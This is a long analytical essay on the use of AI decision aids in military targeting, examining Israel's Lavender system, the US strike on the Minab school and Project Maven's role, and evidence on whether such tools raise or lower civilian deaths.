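The claim that the IDF makes no such predictions is hard to reconcile with a lecture that "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranks the results and sets a threshold, but people make the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, but three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scores each person in much the same way.

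The rest of the denial could accurately describe the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. A database that is formally only a source of leads can still serve as a target list if staff skip the checks that are supposed to follow. Directives can't show whether staff skipped those checks in October 2023.

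### What the Washington Post added

The Post's investigation confirmed the core of Abraham's report but described the checks as more varied. Two people said that before the war, staff needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. The IDF cut this to one when the war began. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male. One person considered halving the work acceptable in wartime but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

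Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. B. was describing one step for one class of target, so his figure of 20 seconds is compatible with this range but doesn't represent Israeli targeting in general.

The Post also found weaknesses that even a diligent commander could not have seen. Reports to senior officers did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew which it was. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood important slang.

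Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, read this reporting as evidence that the confidence levels and rules commanders accepted explain more than operators' excessive trust in a machine. Abraham's evidence largely supports this reading. His sources said the army measured Lavender's accuracy, judged 90% good enough and then authorised its sweeping use. One said that staff handled mistakes "statistically". An officer who follows such a rule may have no automation bias, and the experiments on Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* found none.

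### What the software did and what commanders decided

The order of events helps to separate the army's tolerance for civilian deaths from its heavy reliance on Lavender, because the tolerance came first. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports that a later investigation examined dozens of military records and found an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on a much wider range of targets, including low-ranking fighters, at a risk of up to 20 civilian deaths. By Abraham's account, the army gave its blanket approval for Lavender's lists about two weeks later.

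It also broke sharply with earlier practice. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level target. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, drawing on soldiers' testimonies, put the ratio in this war at about 15 civilians for a low-level target.

Lavender made it practical to use the new permission on a large scale. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. Officers could hardly have attacked tens of thousands of them by name without some automated way to identify them. The tracking software removed another limit. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and that nobody senior made such decisions.

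Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. He recounts an exchange, reported in the Israeli press, between the chief of staff and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu two days into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had hit 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

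The exchange is good evidence that the pressure for more strikes came from the top, but weaker evidence that AI was indispensable, because an army that doesn't care about targets can destroy a city without a list of names. The software gave the army a way to present mass bombing as thousands of separately approved strikes, a point Ben Daniel also makes. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions.

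The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks into the war, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, much of this bombing happened before the army gave Lavender its blanket approval, and the software may account for fewer of the deaths than the headlines suggested.

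### Reporting since 2025

Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in the Associated Press article *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of commercial AI from American companies to track alleged militants in Gaza and Lebanon.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, with testimony from 24 military insiders. One said that, under official orders, 20 expected civilian deaths became the benchmark for strikes on junior Hamas members. The IDF now acknowledges that commanders used numerical thresholds. It says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. The dispute is now over whether anyone weighed each case when a strike fell below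 the threshold.

The film also includes a permitted error rate of 15%, according to a Guardian review that appears as Formosa Deportiva's *NAZA review*. On a list of 37,000 people, 15% would be 5,550. This figure does not replace the 10%, because it is the rate commanders were willing to tolerate rather than a measured one.

The film's gravest claim is that commanders approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians for one target. The IDF denies planning, approving or carrying out anything close to it. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the claim rests on one interviewee, that the film-makers did not ask the IDF for a response beforehand, and that the 24 witnesses discuss different subjects and so don't all corroborate one another. According to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, the Guardian, which produced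 the film, answers that the team interviewed more than 100 sources over three years and checked testimony against leaked classified documents. The Guardian has not published those documents with the film, so the figure of 500 still rests on one person's account.

The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who produce early estimates but don't make the final decision on a strike. Planners may later choose a smaller bomb, warn residents or cancel the attack. This is a reasonable objection to the claim about 500 deaths, since the witness may have seen an early estimate. It is a much weaker objection to the claims about Lavender, because the intelligence officers themselves were responsible for verifying who a target was.

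Nobody has published a count of the people who died because Lavender marked them, or of how many were fighters. In January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted that around 70,000 people had died in total, but that figure doesn't separate out the strikes that began with a Lavender score. The IDF may not be able to produce such a count either. In earlier wars its intelligence staff checked after each assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that the army stopped doing this for junior targets to save time, and that staff moved on to the next target after the air force reported whether the building had blown up.

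## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school, and what part did AI play?

Outsiders know far more about who died in the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab than about who died because of a Lavender score. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people killed in the strike on 28 February 2026, including 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor lowered Iran's official toll from 168 to 156 in April, but many news reports still use higher figures.

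The strike came on the first morning of the war. Staff had just told the children that the school was closing and were phoning parents, many of whom had half an hour or less to get there. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The building would presumably have been empty at night, but planners restrict an attack to the night, as in the sample record for a headquarters, only if they know that civilians use the place by day.

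Both missiles were Tomahawks, which the US Navy fires from long range at coordinates that planners supply. There was no pilot overhead who might have seen children in the yard, so any correction had to come before launch.

### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters responsible for the campaign. He ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to conduct it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the general's findings reached Centcom in April and stayed there for review.

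Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had not begun its own separate review by early July. The DIA almost always reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this for Minab. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years.

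In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) demanded the complete inquiry and a public version within a week. By October, senior Pentagon officials were planning to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require them to give it to a committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, but the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) cited The Atlantic as reporting that the government had still not given the causes of the strike.

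Anyone can check the satellite images and the names of the dead, but the accounts of the analyst's missed remark, the bypassed warnings, the reliance on Maven and the missing civilian-harm review all come from unnamed sources. Many of them had direct knowledge, and separate news organisations have reported some of the same failures. However, the sources may be protecting their own offices, and they have described only parts of a long document.

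### A naval compound that became a school

In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate school entrance. The fullest account of the strike, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, says the walls and entrances were finished in 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A picture from December 2025, two months before the strike, shows dozens of people apparently playing in the yard.

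An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person. The military reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks about images have historically had no connection to it. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule.

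According to the June article in the Los Angeles Times, Pentagon doctrine still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can cause checks against both lists to fail. If staff checked the Minab coordinates against the no-strike list, they were probably consulting the same database that described the school as a military site.

Accounts of the target entry differ. *The New York Times*' "US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran" (2026) reports that the DIA's target coding labelled the school building as a military target when it went to Centcom. Most accounts describe the supposed target as a naval facility. But according to Newser, people familiar with the operation said that the military had categorised the building as a factory and might have confused it with a nearby arms depot. An Iranian news agency cited by Airwars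 described a furniture and appliance workshop in the school's complex, which might explain the "factory" label. If staff confused two buildings, updating the record for one of them might not have prevented the mistake.

In all these versions, the school was the intended target. The reported coding means that the missiles did not simply miss the military site, which was less than 100 yards away, so more accurate missiles would also have hit the school. The Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times that the main problem was how close the site was to the school, but he had no inside knowledge.

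Iran's navy had also received less attention than other targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that the DIA had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. The Pentagon had found outdated targeting data elsewhere. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. In 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible, the military began to update several thousand old targets there. Updating the critical ones took more than a year.

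### Warnings that commanders bypassed

By February 2026 there was much less time to finalise targets, because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Analysts reportedly updated mobile and more threatening targets first. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that fixed places like the school were a lower priority and remained largely unverified.

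Ranking records by how likely a target is to move makes military sense, since targets such as missile launchers change location. But analysts who do this will tend to leave schools and clinics in former barracks until last, because buildings don't move.

The system used to develop targets warned users that some records were years out of date and needed rechecking, according to CNN's three sources. Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the same reporting, adds that a senior officer had to approve a site with outdated records before it could join the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the one in Minab. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike.

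If this is right, the commanders overrode a correct warning from the software, so their mistake at this step was not trusting it too much. But the warning indicated only that the record was old, not that children were in the building. CNN also reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so commanders may have seen the same warning on many files. It would then have given them little help in choosing which targets to worry about.

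Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a place is. The joint doctrine makes this step optional once a command has assembled its list. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed targets before the attack, but it remains unclear whether it used vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

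Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for the work. Most of the other critics quoted in the press were anonymous.

### From Maven to the first day's targets

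The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list because it could threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, that staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets. The site still had its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

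It is unclear how much of this recommendation was automatic. Maven can suggest and rank targets, but staff can also use it to sort targets they have chosen themselves. In either case, the site's priority came from a false description, so better ranking would not have helped. A program that gives a high value to the Guard's naval facilities will rank a school highly if it is recorded as one.

Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes checking how each target serves the operation's aims. The officials said that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. They did not describe everything that staff stopped doing, but the faster process gave people fewer opportunities to open an individual file and question why a naval facility had a football pitch.

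### The missing civilian-harm review

A civilian harm mitigation team might have asked that question. Such teams map civilian life around targets, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, cuts across the Pentagon reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a few posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

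No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Without that involvement, a team of ten would have had little more influence than one person.

The team's absence mattered because its job was to look for civilians, while most other reviewers were assessing a military target. Someone who starts with a civilian map of Minab may notice the school first, as long as the map doesn't come from the target database.

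### What part did AI play?

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. No public evidence suggests that an algorithm mistook the school for a naval building. The classification was older than Project Maven, and people had failed to correct it for years.

By contrast, the officials involved in the inquiry allege that some people at Centcom relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. Maven did not flag a problem with Minab, and staff apparently took this as a reason to go ahead.

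This would be an error of omission, because the software did not flag the problem and staff missed it. Staff could have relied on the outdated record even if Maven never marked it as current, as long as they believed the software would flag outdated records. None of the experiments on cadets or Israeli personnel tested this kind of error. An officer who distrusts every recommendation may still assume that the software has checked the underlying data.

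The officials could not explain why staff expected this. A lack of formal training on Maven may have been the reason. If so, blaming the users' psychology would miss part of the cause. Staff may have had a consistent but false idea of what the product did.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract.

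Palantir's defence is strong on the school's classification but weaker on what users believed, because a contract that few of them have read will not correct a false impression. Some Palantir employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company may have had a chance to notice the misunderstanding. After the strike, Palantir built a function for rechecking the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven had not previously done what some of its users expected.

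The allegation of over-reliance and CNN's report that warnings did appear could both be true. CNN's sources described messages about the age of records in the system for developing targets, while the inquiry officials described what people expected of Maven. Different people may have used the two systems, or a commander may have dismissed the warning about the records' age on the assumption that Maven would catch anything serious. One group of sources may also be wrong. Which explanation is right affects AI's share of the blame, because waiting for a warning that never came is a different failure from ignoring one that did.

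Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, appears to give the opposite explanation. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. He argues that AI could have prevented the disaster by examining the images more closely or searching the internet. Reuters even found the school in Iranian business listings.

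Albergotti's sources spoke in March, before news of the analyst's remark and the inquiry's findings on Maven. Several of them described how the military usually selects targets, not what it did in this case. They said people would normally look over a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could ask for an automated comparison of old and new images if something seemed odd. But they did not know whether anyone had asked for one for the Minab strike. A reviewer who saw only the old material would have had little reason to ask.

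Albergotti is probably right that suitable software could have found the school. The change to the site was large and visible from above, and software could have searched public sources for it. But an analyst had already found the school in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that wasn't connected to the target list. An automated alert stored in the same tool would have been just as useless. For AI to help, someone has to connect its findings to the target list and make a person responsible for acting on them.

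The two explanations therefore conflict less than Albergotti's headline implies. People left a false record in the database, and others may have trusted software to find such records when it was not doing so. The explanations differ more specifically on whether this trust contributed much to the strike. Only the full inquiry could show which staff trusted the software and what they would otherwise have checked.

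Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day as part of Maven. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows what Claude did with the Minab file, if anything. The inquiry examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but the Pentagon has not disclosed the answer.

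### Would removing one cause have prevented the strike?

The inquiry officials describe smaller failures that added up, not one catastrophic decision. Correcting some of these failures would have been much more likely to save the school than correcting others, though the officials' description can make them all seem equally important. The estimates below assume that the published accounts are accurate.

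| Change | Would it probably have prevented the strike? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entry in the target database | Almost certainly | The base next door would still have been a target |
| Link between the analyst's tool and the database | Probably | Someone still had to act on the remark |
| Fresh check of records marked as old | Probably | Staff needed recent images or public sources |
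| Review by the civilian harm team | Perhaps | The team might not have reached this site |
| Staff who knew that Maven did not check the data | Perhaps | They might not have checked it themselves |
| More time, with the same sources | Probably not | Earlier reviews had not corrected the entry |
| No Maven | Probably not | The false entry and the military priority would have remained |

Albergotti cites military experts who said that the building would have come off the list if the record had identified it as a school. A link between the systems would have made its removal much more likely, but it could also have produced another unread message. In a letter to Hegseth, US senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts and what happens to a target after they do. That procedure matters as much as the link, which would have worked best if an unresolved doubt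 had blocked the target until somebody settled it.

Rechecking the old records was probably the best late chance to catch the error. Suppose 500 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried warnings that their records were old, and an analyst needed two hours to compare each with recent images and public maps. Twelve analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish those 1,000 hours of work in a week, and the senators say the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The update for North Korea took far longer, but it involved several thousand targets and new satellite collection, and rebuilding every file is a much bigger job than looking for obvious signs of civilian use.

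The civilian harm team's role is harder to judge, and the officials said it was unclear whether its checks would have raised questions about Minab. Ten people working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about 100 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have had about ten minutes. Somebody looking for civilians could well have found the school in 100 minutes, since it had its own website. But a real team would have had other duties and might have concentrated on targets in large cities.

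Extra time would have helped only if staff had used it to check new information. The military had reviewed the building several times between 2019 and the war without correcting the database. If those reviewers relied on old pictures and the existing label, another hour with the same material would probably have led to the same conclusion.

Staff who understood Maven's limits might have ordered their own check, or might have approved the site under the same pressure. Removing Maven would have slowed work on the target list and perhaps reduced the number of targets on the first day. But the Guard's navy was a high priority for Centcom, so the Minab site might well have stayed on a shorter list.

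## Have these tools reduced or increased civilian harm overall?

The Minab case can't show whether decision aids make war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Casualty figures may never reflect some benefits of these tools, because outsiders can't count the strikes that officers cancel when software spots children. But armed forces have published very little evidence of such benefits, and the best-known public comparison, from Somalia, shows more deaths after the software arrived.

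### How the tools could protect civilians

The ICRC already recommends that forces fighting in cities look for signs of civilians in open sources such as the internet. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025, it says AI tools can probably help to collect and summarise this material. Albergotti similarly argues that a wider automated search might have found the Minab school.

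Software can also apply the same check to every target, whereas people miss things. On 1 April 2018, a US task force in Somalia watched live video of a pickup truck and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. It then attacked the truck and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Americans had mistaken the woman and child for a man. The Pentagon's investigation, published in The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), found that staff had followed standard procedures. A program that reliably recognised small children might have led someone to stop the attack. Maven's early algorithms could not do this, and it is unclear whether the task force used them.

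These tools may also help planners choose a better weapon or a safer hour for an attack. The ICRC thinks weaponeering software could help planners avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. But a program can recommend a safer hour only if it has data on what the building is. A headquarters or a school may be nearly empty at night, when homes are full. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia, and found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, says in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* that forces may find it easier to locate a suspect at home at night, when the family is there too.

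Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in an interview reported by The National (2024) that an AI recommendation engine the command tested in exercises in late 2023 "frequently fell short" of people in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. Today's systems are probably much better. But a recommendation can be excellent by military standards without sparing any civilians, so this kind of test would have to score civilian harm separately.

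The ICRC also wants armed forces to consider tools designed specifically for protection, which would track where civilians are, warn troops about them and recognise protective emblems. Palantir goes further and calls Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Stewart and Hinds note in Wavell Room that people often promise that a new military technology will spare civilians, but it does not always do so.

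### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The strike and death counts below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and percentage changes are calculated from those counts.

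| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | +139% |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | +216% |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | +32% |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least +40% |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. By this estimate, the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average accounts for the other 19.

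Looser rules for US strikes are an obvious alternative explanation for both changes. In 2017, about three months after Donald Trump took office, his administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces could attack only people who posed a threat to the United States, and they needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*, they could attack anyone they considered a member of the militant group Al Shabab, with less vetting by other parts of the government. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes, and more dangerous ones, even without Maven.

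The comparison is also harder to interpret because the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. The rules changed roughly eight months before Maven arrived. Comparing those eight months with the period after December would give a better idea of Maven's effect, although the number of strikes would be small.

Later events in Somalia also suggest that policy affected the number of strikes more than software did. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US air strikes there in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though the Pentagon was expanding Maven during his presidency.

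Chance could also explain part of the change. The reported proportions are consistent with civilian harm in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones. With those counts, a rough calculation that treats the strikes as independent shows that a gap at least this large would appear about 28% of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The rise in the number of strikes, however, is far too big to dismiss as chance.

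The death counts are also uncertain. The study gives a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The Airwars figure covers only incidents that the US military has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the evidence as fair, so the study probably includes weaker allegations. Airwars also notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. A change in who collects the reports can alter a count even if the number of deaths stays the same.

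Official figures don't provide a firmer basis for an answer. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars put the civilian toll in Somalia at up to 6,800% above what US Africa Command acknowledged. That discrepancy is too large for the figures to show any plausible effect of a detection program.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, though he doesn't claim that it caused the increase. The numbers support this. They are equally compatible with Maven making strikes somewhat safer while looser rules made them much more dangerous, and with Maven making matters worse. There is some reason to suspect that it made matters worse. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there, which may have made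 it an attractive place to try out immature software.

### The vehicle near Barisha

A strike in Syria gives more direct evidence of how a detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

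In 2026, Manson's book revealed Maven's role for the first time. The US military had rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of its accuracy would count the detection as a success. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the software identified the people inside. The commander had troops on the ground and presumably very little time, so an unexplained vehicle nearby would have looked dangerous whether a person or the software had spotted it.

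The men would quite likely have lived if Maven had not been in use, since the observers had overlooked them, though the observers might still have noticed the vehicle a minute later. The software searched more widely than people could, as its supporters hope it will. Whether a wider search protects civilians depends on what the staff are looking for and how they respond. With the same detection, a commander could have asked for a closer look or ordered a warning shot.

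### Deaths per strike and deaths in total

Even if decision aids make the average strike safer, more civilians may die because forces may carry out more strikes. Suppose a force used to carry out 100 strikes that killed 50 civilians in total. A new tool cuts average deaths per strike by 30%, from 0.5 to 0.35, but the force now carries out 300 strikes. Total deaths rise to 105.

If the number of strikes grows by a factor of k, deaths per strike must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/k to keep total deaths the same. That is a fall of two-thirds for three times as many strikes and 90% for ten times as many. In Somalia, where strikes increased 2.4-fold, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, but they rose.

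The average number of deaths per strike can also fall without anybody becoming safer. If the force in the example adds 100 strikes on remote, empty depots to its original 100, the average halves, but the same 50 people die.

The 2025 US campaign against the Houthis in Yemen shows that total civilian deaths can be high even when deaths per strike are relatively low. More than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks killed at least 224 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is about 0.22 deaths per strike, much lower than in Somalia in either period, but the total is nearly as high as in the previous 20 years of US strikes in Yemen.

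The Pentagon accepts that two of the Yemen attacks killed civilians, 80 at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Most of those killed at the port worked there. The two attacks account for about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum civilian death toll for the campaign, so a couple of decisions about what to attack can affect the toll more than a small improvement across a thousand strikes. Moore told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by BNN Bloomberg, that Centcom had used AI to help find rocket launchers in Yemen as early as 2024, but the public record doesn't show what part AI played in either of these attacks.

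The choice between the two measures depends on what the force would have done without the tool. If commanders would have attacked the same places anyway, with less information, deaths per strike is the right measure and a 30% fall saves lives. If they could attack three times as many places only because the tool found and processed them, the deaths in those extra strikes should also be counted among the tool's effects. The second case seems closer to what the makers of these tools are selling. Shyam Sankar of Palantir told Bloomberg, in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, that the technology made American service members "50 times more productive" than the adversary.

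Supporters could reply that more strikes may end a war sooner, or replace artillery and street fighting that would have killed more people. Palantir also argues that its technology deters wars altogether. Any of these effects could outweigh a higher number of deaths from strikes, but supporters would have to show that the war was shorter or that the other fighting decreased, which can't be established from a count of targets struck.

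### What a fair comparison would need

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically. He also expects the effect to differ by task, so a tool might improve planning but worsen identification.

A study would first have to establish which strikes involved the software, and the US military may not be able to tell. In February 2024, a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. US strikes hit more than 85 targets that night, and Moore had said that Maven's algorithms helped to identify targets for them. A Centcom spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting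 process, then said that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

These exchanges appear in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they have not so far examined the technology used to select the target. The NGA, which runs Maven's image models, puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. Keeping that notice attached to the file through to the strike record would help a great deal.

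An evaluator would need several kinds of record, most of them in government hands:

| Record | What it could reveal | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System logs, including the software version, what it displayed and what the user did | Which strikes involved the tool, and how | The commands, the NGA and possibly Palantir |
| Rejected nominations, with reasons | How often the tool proposed civilian sites, and how often its warnings stopped an attack | Targeting staff in each command |
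| Investigated outcomes | Who died, and how this compares with the estimate | The commands, with separate evidence from monitors, reporters and families |
| Rules in force, type of target, place and hour | Which strikes are similar enough to compare | The commands and the Pentagon |

Rejected nominations are easy to overlook because they cause no deaths. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of which are civilian sites, and staff reject 90 of those sites. The strike records will include only the other ten, so the tool will look far more accurate than it was. Strike records also leave out attacks that a tool helped prevent. If software warns of civilians in 50 cases and commanders call off the attacks, the only evidence that it saved anyone will be in the log of cancelled strikes.

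The evaluator also needs a comparison group to separate the tool's effect from that of changes in the rules. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rose from 14% to 20% in Somalia, and from 14% to 23% in a country where the United States loosened its rules in the same way but didn't introduce Maven. Maven might then have prevented some harm. If the share in the other country rose only to 16%, Maven would look harmful. A stronger design would give a new version of the tool to randomly chosen units first and compare them with units still waiting for it. The comparison would have to include total deaths, in case the units with the tool attacked more often.

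Such a study would need about 600 strikes with the tool and 600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 14% at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Somalia's numbers are much too small. The 2026 Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, had more than enough strikes, but a comparison would work only if some of them did not involve the tool and investigators found out who died in each group.

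The Pentagon has been cutting back its ability to measure civilian harm. Its inspector general reported in May that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks such harm, according to The Intercept (2026). On the same day, the top US commander in the Iran war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's centre for preventing civilian casualties had lost staff, scrapped its database of harm records and begun developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Faster assessments could help families, who wait a long time for an answer. But an assistant that wrongly dismissed reports of civilian deaths would make the targeting software look safer than it is, so somebody would have to check a sample of its rejections by hand.

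## How do the risks differ from those of autonomous weapons?

Missing records also make it hard to compare decision aids with autonomous weapons, which diplomats worry about more. Larson (2026) reports in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in battle, but that experts know of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous one directly targeted people. Whether such a case exists depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun note that some people include landmines, which need no AI and have killed civilians for generations.

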